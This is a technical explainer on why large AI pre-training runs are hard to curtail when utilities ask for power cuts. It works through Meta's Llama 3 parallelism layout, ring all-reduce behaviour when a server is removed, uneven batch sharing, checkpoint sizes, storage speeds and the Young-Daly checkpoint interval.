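# Why large AI pre-training runs are hard to curtail

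## How a run is spread over thousands of GPUs, and what curtailing it means

A pre-training run is the long first stage in making a large AI model, when the model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text, from trillions of examples. The developer runs this stage as a single job on thousands of GPUs for weeks or months. "GPU" here means any accelerator chip that does the arithmetic, including Google's TPUs. Curtailing a run means deliberately cutting its power or its machines for a limited time.

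Utilities increasingly ask large customers to use less power when electricity is short, and some computing can be cut back without much trouble. A data centre that answers search queries can switch off a tenth of its servers and send the queries to the others. A pre-training run cannot drop a tenth of its GPUs this way, because they all work on one calculation and must all finish a step before any can begin the next.

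Developers accept this dependence because one chip has neither the speed nor the memory for the job. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM*, Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues (2021) estimated that training GPT-3 on a single GPU of the day would take about 288 years. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Meta's Llama 3 405B has 405 billion, which fill 810 gigabytes at two bytes each, while the GPUs that trained it in 2024 had 80 gigabytes of memory apiece. Training also needs memory for several other sets of numbers of comparable size.

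### Servers, NVLink domains and the network between them

Meta's 2024 run is a useful, if dated, example because the company published its layout in unusual detail and the layout is simple enough to calculate with. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes servers with eight GPUs and two CPUs each. NVLink, NVIDIA's short-range link, connected the eight GPUs. A set of GPUs connected this way is called an NVLink domain. In Meta's cluster each server was one domain, while in NVIDIA's recent racks a domain includes 72 GPUs. Traffic between domains travels over the scale-out fabric, a network of switches and optical links that runs on either InfiniBand or Ethernet.

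The fabric is much the slower of the two. Fan, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Tensor Parallelism*, give the figures for NVIDIA's GB300 machines: 900 gigabytes per second for each GPU inside the domain, and a nominal 100 between domains. NVIDIA has doubled both for its newer Vera Rubin platform, so the ratio stays at nine to one. (The published numbers hide this a little. The company counts NVLink traffic in both directions and quotes network speed in bits.)

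Distance within the network matters too. Meta grouped its racks into pods of 3,072 GPUs. All the GPUs in a pod could send data to each other at full speed at once, but the links between pods had only a seventh of the capacity needed for that. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later Meta cluster of about 100,000 GPUs, spread over several buildings. There, a message to a nearby rack takes seven times as long as one within a rack, and a message to another building takes thirty times as long. Engineers therefore divide the work so that the GPUs that exchange data most often are close together.

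### Three ways to divide the work

Data parallelism is the oldest method. Several copies of the model each process different text. For its share of the text, each copy computes a gradient, which gives for every weight the direction and amount of change that would reduce the prediction error. The copies then combine their gradients and all make the same change. With $R$ copies that have processed equal amounts of text, the combined gradient is the average

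$$g = \frac{1}{R}\,(g_1 + g_2 + \dots + g_R).$$

An all-reduce computes the sum, with every participant contributing numbers and receiving the total. This happens once per optimizer step, which is one update of the weights. If one copy of the model drops out, the average of the rest is still a usable gradient, but it is based on less text.

Data parallelism alone cannot train a large model, because a full copy of the model would have to fit on each GPU. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy and colleagues, 2025) points out that the number of copies also cannot exceed the number of samples in a batch, and that enlarging the batch too far makes the model worse.

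Tensor parallelism splits the individual layers. A language model is a stack of similar layers, and most of the work in each consists of multiplying large matrices. In one common block, the input $X$ meets a first weight matrix $A$, then a simple function $f$, then a second matrix $B$. Eight GPUs can share this if each holds an eighth of the columns of $A$ and the matching rows of $B$. GPU number $i$ computes $f(XA_i)B_i$, and the block's output is the sum

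$$Z = f(XA_1)B_1 + f(XA_2)B_2 + \dots + f(XA_8)B_8.$$

This sum has the same form as the average of gradients, but no term can be left out. Omitting one gives the output of a model with an eighth of the matrix missing.

The GPUs also have to compute this sum far more often. In the scheme of Narayanan and colleagues, each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass for every microbatch (a small portion of the batch that goes through the model together). The GPUs have little else to do during an all-reduce, because the next multiplication needs the result. Fan and colleagues note that the exchange can overlap with computation only if the multiplications are split into smaller pieces, which GPUs handle less efficiently. Tensor parallelism stays inside the NVLink domain because the GPUs would be idle too much of the time if they did these exchanges over the fabric.

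Pipeline parallelism gives successive groups of layers to successive groups of GPUs, called stages. The first stage runs its layers on a microbatch, passes the result to the next stage and starts on another microbatch. Each handover goes only from one stage to its neighbour, so it suits the slower fabric. For one Llama 3 sequence of 8,192 tokens, each handover carries about 134 million numbers. Each tensor all-reduce involves as many, but a stage of eight layers performs 32 all-reduces per microbatch and hands over only once in each direction. Some GPUs are idle while the pipeline fills and drains around every optimizer step.

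Two other methods are common. Sharded data parallelism splits the weights, gradients or optimizer records among the data-parallel GPUs instead of storing them all in every copy, and each GPU fetches the missing pieces when it needs them. Expert parallelism places different sub-networks ("experts") on different GPUs, in models where each token passes through only a few of many experts.

### The 16,384-GPU layout

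3D parallelism uses data, tensor and pipeline parallelism together. For the main stage of the 405B run at full size, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* lists a tensor degree of 8, a pipeline degree of 16 and a data degree of 128:

$$8 \times 16 \times 128 = 16{,}384 \text{ GPUs}.$$

Since a server has eight GPUs, one server is one tensor group. It holds about eight of the model's 126 layers. Sixteen servers in a row hold the whole model, and these 128 GPUs form a replica. There are 128 replicas, or 2,048 servers in all. Every GPU belongs to one group of each kind:

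| | GPUs in a group | Number of groups | Exchange | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tensor | 8 | 2,048 | partial results, several times in every layer | NVLink, inside the server |
| Pipeline | 16 | 1,024 | layer outputs and their gradients, once per microbatch each way | fabric, between neighbouring stages |
| Data | 128 | 128 | gradients of the weights, once per optimizer step | fabric, across the cluster |

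Meta changed this layout during the run. One stage used 8,192 GPUs and 64 replicas. For very long texts, Meta also split each sequence over 16 GPUs, which left only eight data-parallel groups.

*H2* (2025), a paper on training with mixed types of chip, calls 3D parallelism the most common strategy in large-model pre-training. Larger NVLink domains are changing that. Fan and colleagues ran a model of two trillion parameters on 12,288 GPUs with no pipeline, dividing most of its non-expert weights over groups of 64 GPUs inside 72-GPU domains. On a smaller test model, their method was about 30 percent faster than a well-tuned 3D layout. A 2026 run could well have 1 pipeline stage where Meta's layout has 16, and could split weights over groups of 64 GPUs instead of 8. It would still have groups that can't work without all their members, and copies of the model that share out the training text.

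### From data to weight update

One optimizer step in Meta's layout starts with 2,048 sequences of text, about 16 million tokens, and each replica receives 16 sequences. The first server of a replica turns the tokens into numbers and runs them through its layers, with its eight GPUs summing partial results as they go. It passes the output to the second server, and so on to the sixteenth, where the program computes the error by comparing the model's predictions with the actual next tokens.

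The calculation then runs backwards through the same servers. Each GPU computes the gradients for the roughly 3.2 billion weights it holds and adds them up over the replica's 16 sequences. It then combines its totals with those of the 127 GPUs that hold the same weights in the other replicas. A rule called the optimizer uses the combined gradients to update the weights. All replicas now have identical weights again, and the next step can start.

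A step of this kind takes a little over six seconds at the speed Meta reported, assuming the usual rule of thumb of six operations per weight per token. At that speed, the run's whole budget of $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations would take 67 days without interruptions.

Engineers can start some of the gradient exchange while the backward calculation is still running. But the update cannot go ahead until the last gradient has arrived, so one slow participant, called a straggler, delays all 16,384 GPUs. Engineers accept this wait for the sake of model quality, though the hardware does not require it. Asynchronous methods, in which machines update the weights without waiting for each other, have existed for years. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, notes that these methods lose some accuracy and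 converge less well.

The same paper shows how this lockstep affects power draw. A GPU draws close to its maximum rated power while computing, but may draw little more than its idle power while exchanging gradients or saving its state. Since all the GPUs change phase together, the load of a large site can swing by tens of megawatts, at intervals ranging from about a second to tens of seconds. A run's power therefore drops deeply but very briefly all the time, whereas curtailment requires a sustained reduction.

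### What a checkpoint contains

A checkpoint is a saved copy of everything the run needs to resume. It contains the model's weights and the optimizer's state, which for AdamW, a common optimizer, includes two running averages for every weight. Without these averages, the resumed run would update the weights differently than if it had never stopped. The checkpoint also records the run's position in the data and in its training schedule, so that the run doesn't repeat or skip text.

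When the job ends, it loses every step completed since the last checkpoint, along with the intermediate results and partly summed gradients of the current step. The run has to repeat that work when it resumes.

In Meta's run, each GPU saved between one megabyte and four gigabytes. If every GPU had saved the maximum, the total would have been about 65 terabytes, which Meta's storage could write in about half a minute at its sustained rate of two terabytes per second. A minute's warning is therefore enough time to save the run before stopping it, so saving adds little to the loss from a stop. The run can also resume on a different arrangement of machines if its software, like that of Fan and colleagues, labels each saved piece with its place in the full matrix.

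### Stopping, slowing and removing

An operator who has to curtail a run can stop it, slow it or take machines out of it.

To stop a run, the operator lets the current step finish, saves a checkpoint and ends the job. The GPUs then sit idle, take on other work or are switched off. When the run resumes, it has the same weights and the same place in the data, so it produces the same model, apart from small rounding differences, but later. Stopping cuts power more than any other method. At 700 watts each, the GPUs in Meta's run could draw up to 11.5 megawatts, not counting processors, network and cooling, and a stop reduces that to the idle level or to zero. The drop can be too steep, because utilities may limit how many megawatts per second a customer sheds. Choukse and colleagues describe software that smooths such drops by running dummy calculations, which wastes energy. If the power goes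 out before the run can save, it also loses the steps since the last checkpoint.

Slowing the run keeps every GPU in the job. Operators usually do this with a power cap, a limit on the watts a GPU may draw, which the chip stays within by lowering its clock speed. Each step takes longer, but the batch, gradients and updates don't change, and the operator can remove the cap without restarting anything. Power falls only partway because the GPUs keep computing and the rest of the site keeps running. The cap also has to be even across servers. If the operator slows a single server, the other 2,047 wait for it at every step, so the whole run slows down to save power on eight GPUs.

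Removing some of the machines is the most awkward of the three options, though it looks like the natural way to save part of the power. Suppose the operator takes out one of Meta's 2,048 servers. Its replica now lacks about eight layers. The replica's other 15 servers still work, but they cannot run the model without those layers, so 120 healthy GPUs drop out along with the eight removed. Arfeen and colleagues describe the same effect for failures, where one broken GPU disables its tensor group and therefore the whole replica. In this layout, it therefore makes sense to remove whole replicas, each with 128 GPUs rated at about 90 kilowatts in total. To shed a quarter of the load, the operator would remove 32 replicas. Any GPU that drops out of the job but stays switched on still draws its idle power.

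Removing replicas is also the only method that can alter the training itself. With fewer replicas, either each step covers less text or the remaining replicas process the missing share and take longer. Arfeen and colleagues treat a fixed batch size as a requirement and reject simply dropping a replica's samples. Salpekar and colleagues let the batch size vary while a replica recovers and found no significant harm to the final model, though they extrapolate this from experiments on 256 GPUs. These positions conflict less than they seem to, because a brief one percent dip in batch size differs from training for days with three quarters of the batch. Sharding adds a second complication. Meta's run spread its optimizer state over the data-parallel GPUs, so removing a replica also removes part of that state, which the run must copy out beforehand or recover from a checkpoint.

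Ordinary training software cannot do any of this while a job is running. Salpekar and colleagues explain that its communication libraries generally need a complete list of participants when the job starts and do not accept changes afterwards. A partial reschedule, which means taking some machines out and rearranging the work on the rest, usually requires stopping the whole job at a checkpoint and restarting it in a smaller layout. For a brief curtailment, it can therefore have all the drawbacks of a full stop while saving less power.

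### Who asks for the cut

Grid operators and utilities usually want power use cut by a given number of megawatts, within a given time and for a given number of hours. NVIDIA's *How AI Factories Can Help Relieve Grid Stress* describes a test in Phoenix in which the local utility, SRP, requested a 25 percent cut from a cluster. The cluster ramped down over 15 minutes and held the cut for three hours. Fifteen minutes is long enough to run well over a hundred training steps like Meta's and save a checkpoint, so a request like this lets the cluster's operator choose the method.

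In *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* (November 2026), OpenAI pledges to design future campuses to reduce demand when the grid is under strain. Geman (2026) reports in *OpenAI pledges data center power cuts* that OpenAI will settle the size, speed and duration of the cuts with each utility, and that it has pledged cuts of up to a gigawatt at a planned campus in Georgia. A gigawatt is nearly ninety times the rated draw of the GPUs in Meta's run, but the pledge covers the whole campus, where a training run may be one of several loads.

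If a site has generators, it can take less power from the grid without affecting the run. Combs (2026), in *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres*, reports an October 2026 order that lets a power distributor direct large customers to switch to their back-up supply. Whether the GPUs then keep running depends on how much of the site's load the back-up supply can carry.

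The need to curtail a run can also arise within the site or the company. On a hot day or after a breakdown, a site may reach the limit of its own transformers or cooling. It may then have only seconds of warning, and the curtailment lasts as long as the repair takes. A power cap suits that case because it needs no checkpoint. The company may also want to pause the run for maintenance, for a safety review or to free the machines for another job. It can then choose when to pause, wait for the next checkpoint and leave the GPUs off for days, without a utility measuring the reduction in power.

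## Calculation: what one missing server does to a step

Meta's layout is regular enough to calculate how switching off one of the 2,048 servers affects a training step. The effect depends on how the GPUs combine gradients, how often they exchange partial results inside the layers, and how long they sit idle while the pipeline fills and drains.

### Adding gradients around a ring

For large amounts of data, GPUs usually carry out an all-reduce in a ring, where each one sends only to the next and receives only from the one before. Suppose four GPUs each hold a gradient and cut it into four chunks. In the first round, each GPU sends a different chunk to the next GPU, which adds its own numbers for that chunk. In the next round, that GPU passes the partial sum on, and the following one adds its numbers too. After three rounds of this phase, called the reduce-scatter, each GPU holds the full sum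 for one chunk. In the second phase, the all-gather, the GPUs pass the summed chunks around the ring for another three rounds, copying them instead of adding to them, until all four have the complete sum.

With $N$ participants each phase takes $N-1$ rounds, and in every round each participant sends one $N$-th of its data. If the gradient takes up $M$ bytes, each participant sends

$$2(N-1)\times\frac{M}{N}=\frac{2(N-1)}{N}\,M,$$

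which stays just under $2M$ however long the ring is. Avesani, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *The Life of a Token*, contrast this with a naive version in which every GPU sends its whole gradient to every other GPU, or $(N-1)M$ bytes each. The ring is as economical as an all-reduce among the participants can be. *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication* (2023) restates a theorem of Patarasuk and Yuan that at least one participant must send $2(N-1)M/N$ bytes. The proof dates from 2009, and *Communication optimization strategies for distributed deep neural network training* (2020) credits Baidu with bringing the ring into deep learning.

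In Meta's layout a data-parallel ring has 128 members, one from each replica. A replica also happens to contain 128 GPUs, so each GPU holds the gradients for $405/128 \approx 3.2$ billion weights. At two bytes per number that is about 6.3 gigabytes, of which the GPU sends

$$\frac{2\times127}{128}\times 6.3 \approx 12.6 \text{ gigabytes}.$$

Each GPU had a 400-gigabit-per-second link to the fabric, or 50 gigabytes per second. At that rate the exchange takes about a quarter of a second, or 4 percent of a six-second step, whereas the naive version would take 16 seconds.

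This estimate assumes that every link runs at full speed and that starting a message takes no time. *Accelerating ALLREDUCE with a Persistent Straggler* (Devraj, Ding et al., 2025) uses a standard model of communication time that can test the second assumption. In it, a message of $s$ bytes takes $\alpha + s\beta$ seconds, where $\alpha$ is a fixed start-up time and $\beta$ is the time per byte. The ring needs 254 rounds, and Meta reported delays of up to tens of microseconds across its network. At 30 microseconds a round, the start-up times add only about 8 milliseconds.

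The estimate also simplifies what Meta did. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, the run performed only the reduce-scatter on its gradients, at four bytes per number, because each GPU needed only its own share of the sum to update its share of the optimizer state. This happens to move the same 12.6 gigabytes. The GPUs must then collect the updated weights from each other, which adds 6.3 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and brings the total time to nearly 0.4 seconds.

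### Why the ring stops when one member is absent

Suppose GPU 57 fails just after the exchange has begun. GPU 58 can still send its own first chunk, but it receives nothing, so it has no partial sum to pass on in the second round. GPU 59 therefore stalls in the second round, GPU 60 in the third, and so on. Each chunk is about 49 megabytes and takes about a millisecond to send, so all 127 remaining GPUs are waiting within about an eighth of a second. If GPU 57 is missing before the exchange begins, the exchange does not start, because, as Devraj and colleagues explain, the widely used libraries make every GPU wait at a barrier until the whole group has arrived.

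A single missing GPU also holds up the total when the GPUs are arranged in a tree instead of a ring. *Demystifying NCCL* (2025) describes how a GPU in the middle of a tree has to receive its children's sums before it can send its own upwards. Communication libraries use trees mainly for small messages, because a tree of 128 GPUs needs about 14 rounds where the ring needs 254.

In principle the other 127 GPUs could reconnect without the missing one and average the remaining gradients, but standard software fixes the membership when the job starts. NCCL, NVIDIA's communication library, puts the GPUs in a group called a communicator and gives each a number, its rank. The ranks and the size of the group determine which GPU sends to which and where the chunk boundaries fall, so all members need to use the same list. NVIDIA's *Creating a Communicator* describes a fixed assignment of ranks to GPUs,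 and NVIDIA's *Building Scalable and Fault-Tolerant NCCL Applications* calls the set of members "immutable" once the communicator exists. After a fault, even the healthy members are likely to return an error or hang. They must all abort the old communicator and create a new one.

Speed is one reason for this rigidity. Salpekar and colleagues note that NCCL drives its exchanges from the GPUs, which move data very fast but are poorly suited to the control logic needed to drop or add a connection.

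NVIDIA has loosened the rule somewhat. NCCL 2.27 added a function that builds a smaller communicator from an existing one, and *NCCL Release 2.29.2* lists another that adds members. But NVIDIA's example of resizing is a service that answers queries, where the remaining workers can take over the load. In a training run, a smaller communicator does not restore the layers that the lost GPUs held. Meta has since built an all-reduce that tolerates missing members, but it works only between whole replicas.

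### Exchanges within layers, and idle time in the pipeline

The gradient exchange happens once per step, but the four tensor-parallel exchanges per layer recur with every microbatch. If each microbatch is one sequence, a GPU in Meta's layout takes part in

$$8 \text{ layers}\times 4\times 16 \text{ microbatches}=512$$

of them per step, or one about every 12 milliseconds. Each covers 134 million numbers, and in a ring of eight each GPU sends about 470 megabytes. Over a whole step that comes to 240 gigabytes, nineteen times the gradient traffic. The 50-gigabyte fabric would need 4.8 seconds to carry it, which would nearly double the length of the step. This is why the tensor group stays on NVLink, and it also means that when one of the eight GPUs disappears, the other seven stall almost at once.

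The pipeline adds waiting of its own. Let $p$ be the number of stages and $m$ the number of microbatches that a replica processes per step. As the unit of time, take what one stage needs to run one microbatch forwards and backwards. Every stage then has $m$ units of work. But the last stage cannot start until the first microbatch has passed through all the others, and the first stage cannot finish until the last microbatch has come back. These waits add $p-1$ units, so the step lasts $m+p-1$ units and each GPU is idle for a share of

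$$\frac{p-1}{m+p-1}.$$

With 16 stages and 16 microbatches, the step lasts 31 units and the idle share is $15/31$, or 48 percent. Sending all the text through at once would be even worse. By the formula in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), only one stage would be working at any moment and each would be idle 94 percent of the time.

More microbatches would reduce the waste. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends at least $10(p-1)$ of them to keep the idle share below a tenth. Meta would have needed 150 per replica, or 19,200 sequences per step, more than nine times the batch it used. Arfeen and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as a run grows, because adding replicas divides the same batch into smaller shares. Developers therefore rely on better schedules, and Meta used one that wasted much less than 48 percent. The effect of a missing server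 is still easiest to follow in the simple schedule.

### Switching off one server

If an operator switches off one server in the middle of a step, a replica loses a whole tensor group, and with it one of its 16 stages. The next stage receives no more outputs and the previous one receives no more gradients, so within a few seconds the replica's other 15 servers run out of work they can do.

The other 127 replicas need nothing from the broken replica while they process their own text, so they finish their 16 sequences and reach the gradient exchange at most about six seconds after the switch-off. They stop there because each of the 128 data-parallel groups includes one GPU from the broken replica and so cannot complete its sum. The remaining 16,376 GPUs still work, but all of them are waiting.

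They would keep waiting if nothing intervened. A stalled exchange often produces no clear error message, so Meta's software monitored the exchanges and ended those that had stalled for too long. The job then has to restart from a checkpoint and rebuild its groups.

When a server breaks down, the natural fix is to replace it with a spare, which restores the original layout exactly. This doesn't help with curtailment if the spare draws as much power as the server it replaces. To use less power, the run must continue on 127 replicas.

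### Dividing 2,048 sequences among 127 replicas

The batch of 2,048 sequences gave each of the 128 replicas exactly 16. It does not divide evenly by 127:

$$2{,}048 = 127\times16+16.$$

If the batch size stays the same, 16 replicas must take a seventeenth sequence while 111 replicas keep 16. A replica with 17 microbatches needs $17+15=32$ units in the simple pipeline, where it used to need 31. The other 111 replicas finish one unit earlier and wait. The step is therefore about 3 percent longer, although the run has lost only 0.8 percent of its GPUs and the operator switched off just 0.05 percent. (The software must also weight the average by the number of sequences each replica processed, or the text in the larger shares would count for less.)

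*ElasWave* (2025), a system for training through failures, redistributes the lost work differently. It enlarges the surviving replicas' microbatches without changing how many each replica processes. In its example, three replicas with two samples per microbatch become two replicas with three, so the batch stays the same size and neither replica waits for the other. This works because the lost replica's two samples divide evenly between the two survivors, whereas Meta's 16 leftover sequences can't be shared equally among 127 replicas unless the software splits individual sequences.

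Each replica processes whole sequences, so step time rises in jumps as the operator removes replicas. With 121 replicas left, the largest share is still 17 sequences, so removing seven replicas, or 896 GPUs, lengthens the step by the same 3 percent as removing one. Removing an eighth raises the largest share to 18. An operator who has to give up one replica might therefore as well give up seven and save seven times the power.

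The other option is to let the batch shrink. If every remaining replica keeps its 16 sequences, the batch falls to 2,032, the step still takes 31 units and no replica waits for another. Each step processes 0.8 percent less text, so the run slows in proportion to the GPUs it has lost. Keeping the full batch slows the run by 3 percent.

A change this small should do little harm to the model. Meta doubled the batch size twice during the run, as planned, to keep early training stable and later training efficient. After a large cut in batch size, the developer may have to adjust the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update.

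### The slowest participant sets the pace

The same rule is behind all of these delays. If replica $r$ has $m_r$ microbatches and its stages need a time $t_r$ for each, the length of a step is

$$T=\max_r\,\big[(m_r+p-1)\,t_r\big]+T_{\text{exchange}},$$

where $T_{\text{exchange}}$ is whatever part of the gradient exchange the GPUs have to wait for. The average speed of the replicas does not appear in the formula. Speeding up 127 of them achieves nothing if the last one stays as it is.

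A slow GPU can reduce training throughput more than one that is switched off. Suppose a single GPU runs 10 percent slower than the others. Its seven neighbours wait for it at each of the 512 tensor exchanges, so the whole stage takes 1.1 units per microbatch. The step lengthens from 31 units to $16\times1.1+15=32.6$, an increase of about 5 percent. Removing the replica that contains the slow GPU would reduce throughput by 3 percent.

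Delays of this kind occur, and they tend to come from the same GPU. Devraj and colleagues ran small fine-tuning jobs on servers with four or eight GPUs, three times in each of three environments, and found a straggler in all nine runs. In the worst cases, the last GPU reached the exchange more than 8 milliseconds after the second-to-last in half of all iterations. In one communication group, the same GPU was last 98 percent of the time. Eight milliseconds would hardly matter in a six-second step, and results from eight GPUs are weak evidence of how large the delays would be on 16,384. But a delay that always comes from the same GPU does not average out over time. The paper lists overheating and power-supply problems among the causes. Meta saw the effect at full scale and reported that one straggler could slow down thousands of other GPUs.

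Devraj and colleagues had the waiting GPUs run a reduce-scatter among themselves until the straggler arrived, which made the all-reduce 22 percent faster than standard methods on an eight-GPU server. Their method shortens the exchange that follows the wait but not the wait itself, and the all-reduce still cannot finish without the straggler.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Most of the quarter of a second for gradients does not lengthen the step, because much of the exchange can overlap with the backward calculation. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) describes this overlap on the clusters that trained Meta's Llama 4. Data-parallel exchanges carried a lot of data but often overlapped well with other work, while tensor-parallel exchanges often did not overlap at all.

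Interleaved pipelines change the result more. In the schedule of Narayanan and colleagues, each GPU holds several small, separate groups of layers instead of one continuous block. Work reaches the last GPU sooner, and the waiting shrinks from $p-1$ units to $(p-1)/v$, where $v$ is the number of groups per GPU, but stages hand over work more often. Meta used a schedule of this type, and its description implies one layer per group, so $v=8$. A step then takes $16+15/8\approx17.9$ units, compared with 31 in the simple pipeline.

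An interleaved step has little idle time, so a seventeenth microbatch makes up a larger share of it and lengthens it by nearly 6 percent, almost twice the increase for the simple pipeline. The table extends both calculations to larger cuts, with the batch held at 2,048 sequences.

| Replicas removed | Share of GPUs | Largest number of sequences per replica | Longer step, simple pipeline | Longer step, interleaved |
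|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 17 | 3% | 6% |
| 7 | 5.5% | 17 | 3% | 6% |
| 8 | 6.3% | 18 | 6% | 11% |
| 32 | 25% | 22 | 19% | 34% |
| 64 | 50% | 32 | 52% | 90% |

We can check the last row against Meta's figures, because one stage of the run used 64 replicas with the same batch size. Each GPU performed 430 trillion operations per second in that stage and 400 trillion with 128 replicas. A step on half the GPUs therefore took about 86 percent longer, which is close to the interleaved estimate and far from the simple one. In the interleaved column, removing a quarter of the GPUs makes the step a third longer, so the run loses a quarter of its speed. For large cuts, then, the uneven shares matter little, and the run slows roughly in proportion to the GPUs it loses.

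The software may not accept 17 microbatches. Narayanan and colleagues' interleaved schedule requires the number of microbatches to be a multiple of the number of stages, so the next number allowed after 16 is 32. Meta rewrote the schedule to allow any number. A developer who had not done so would have to change the batch or the layout after losing one server.

Congestion is harder to calculate. A pod of 3,072 GPUs has room for 24 replicas, and its links to other pods can carry the full-speed traffic of about 440 GPUs. If each of the 128 gradient rings visits all its members in one pod before moving to the next, only 128 streams leave the pod at a time, and they fit easily. If the rings changed pods at every hop, all 3,072 GPUs would be sending over those links, and the quarter-second exchange would take seven times as long. Even with a good order, streams can collide on one path while another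 is free. Meta split the traffic between each pair of GPUs into 16 streams to spread it more evenly and used switches with large buffers to absorb bursts. The buffers also helped when slow servers caused data to back up into the network, which Meta called a common problem in training.

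## Models of stopping a run at a checkpoint

Stopping the whole run avoids the uneven shares and incomplete groups that result from switching off one server, but the run loses time. When the instruction to stop arrives, the run writes its state to storage, shuts down, waits for the curtailment to end, then reloads the state and reconnects its GPUs. If the state can't be saved before shutdown, the run must also repeat the work done since its last save.

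Let $C$ be the time for the write, $S$ for the shutdown, $H$ for the wait, $R$ for reloading and reconnecting, and $u$ the training time since the last save. The stop delays the run by

$$C+S+H+R \ \text{ with notice,} \qquad S+H+R+u \ \text{ without.}$$

The wait $H$ is the curtailment itself, so the operator can reduce only the other terms. An abrupt stop also wastes electricity, because the GPUs must repeat the work of $u$.

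A training run loses no steps if it is warned of a stop early enough to save a checkpoint first. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes a routine case in the training of Apertus, an open language model. The supercomputer's scheduler warned each job shortly before its time limit, and the job saved a last checkpoint and exited cleanly. Aupy, Robert and colleagues (2013), in *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction*, treat a warning shorter than the time needed to write a checkpoint as no warning at all.

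If the power fails during a save, the new checkpoint is unusable and the run has to go back to the previous complete one. The software must therefore keep the old checkpoint until the new one is complete. MLCommons, the industry body behind the MLPerf benchmarks, counts a save as complete only when every process has finished, because each process writes a different piece of the state.

Most large runs now save asynchronously, which makes this case more likely. The GPUs copy their state to the server's main memory and continue training while the server sends the copy to storage. *ByteCheckpoint* (Wan, Han and colleagues, 2024) reports that when ByteDance trained a 405-billion-parameter model on 8,960 GPUs, each save paused training for 0.59 seconds but took 51 seconds to complete. Thirty seconds' notice would not have been enough to complete a save in that run.

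If a run starts a save every $T$ minutes and each save takes $w$ minutes to reach storage, the run loses an average of $T/2+w$ minutes of work in a power cut at a random moment. *Optimizing Checkpoint Bandwidth for LLM Training* (Lockwood, 2025) reports 40 minutes between saves and a median of 3.6 minutes per save for a run with 800 billion parameters. In a power cut, that run would have lost about 24 minutes of work on average, with a 9 percent chance that the cut interrupted a save.

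### The size of a checkpoint and the speed of storage

A checkpoint usually holds about 14 bytes per parameter. Two are for the weight itself, four for a more precise copy of it, and eight for the optimizer's two running averages. For 405 billion parameters this gives

$$405\times10^{9}\times14 \approx 5.7 \text{ terabytes}.$$

Measured sizes are close to this. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes training a 102-billion-parameter model on 480 GPUs across 60 servers. Each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes, or 12.7 bytes per parameter. Checkpoint size does not grow with the number of replicas, because they all hold the same weights and the run needs to save only one copy. Meta's run therefore needed far less than the 65 terabytes its GPUs would have written if each had saved its maximum.

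Meta's storage could sustain two terabytes per second, so writing a 5.7-terabyte checkpoint would take less than three seconds. This estimate is based on the stated capacity of 7,500 storage servers working together, which could peak at seven terabytes per second, rather than on a timed checkpoint, though *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that checkpoint writes saturated the storage for short periods.

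Benchmark results come within a factor of about two of that speed, but actual training runs are much slower. Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Aurora's DAOS and Lustre excel in MLPerf Storage Benchmark for large-scale AI* reports nearly one terabyte per second. StorageReview's *MLPerf Storage v3.0* gives a similar figure for the fastest system in the 2026 round, which wrote a checkpoint for 1.25 trillion parameters in under 18 seconds.

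| Storage | Kind of figure | Terabytes per second | Time for 5.7 TB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | stated capacity | 2 | 3 s |
| Aurora supercomputer | benchmark | nearly 1 | 6 s |
| Everpure, 30 data nodes | benchmark | 0.94 | 6 s |
| ByteDance, 405B model | training run | 0.11 | 51 s |
| VAST Data customers, 40 runs | training runs | 0.05 to 0.2 | 28 s to 2 min |
| Lablup's cluster | training run | 0.04 | 2 min 20 s |

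The ByteDance rate assumes 14 bytes per parameter. ByteDance's storage has a stated capacity of 10 terabytes per second, about ninety times the rate of the 405B save. On Lablup's cluster, saves reached 16 percent of the storage's maximum, and write requests spent 93 percent of their time in a queue because dozens of servers sent data at once.

Lockwood's analysis of 85,000 checkpoints suggests another reason, which is that developers don't need faster writes. GPUs can keep working while a checkpoint is written in the background, even if the write is slow, and almost all of the 40 runs spent less than a tenth of their time writing. Lockwood works for VAST Data, a storage vendor, so a finding that customers can manage with less bandwidth doesn't obviously benefit his employer.

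An operator planning a stop should therefore allow a minute or two for writing the checkpoint, rather than three seconds. The write is still often a small part of the interruption. A 51-second write takes up about half a percent of a three-hour curtailment, while Lablup's runs needed 33 minutes on average to load their checkpoint and data at a restart.

### The Young-Daly rule

Saving often costs write time, and saving seldom costs repeated work. The standard compromise comes from John Young (1974) and John Daly (2006). Suppose each save holds up training for a time $C$, saves are $T$ apart, and failures come on average once every $M$. The run loses a share $C/T$ of its time to saving. Each failure destroys half an interval on average, which adds a share $T/2M$. The sum

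$$\frac{C}{T}+\frac{T}{2M}$$

is smallest when the two parts are equal, which gives

$$T=\sqrt{2CM}.$$

Lablup's run had 56.2 hours between abnormal terminations, and each save took about 18 seconds. The rule gives an optimal interval of 45 minutes. The run actually saved every 133 minutes, about three times that interval, but the extra loss was fairly small. It lost 2.2 percent of its time, compared with 1.3 percent at the optimal interval.

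The second example combines the interruption rate in Meta's run, about one every 3.1 hours, with ByteDance's 51-second write. If training paused for the whole write, the best interval between checkpoints would be 18 minutes. If it paused for only 0.59 seconds, the best interval would be just under two minutes. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that the shorter time is the right one to use, because the rule concerns only the part of the save that delays training. The background write adds to the loss at each failure, but by the same amount whatever the interval. The interval also can't be shorter than the background write, because one write has to finish before the next begins.

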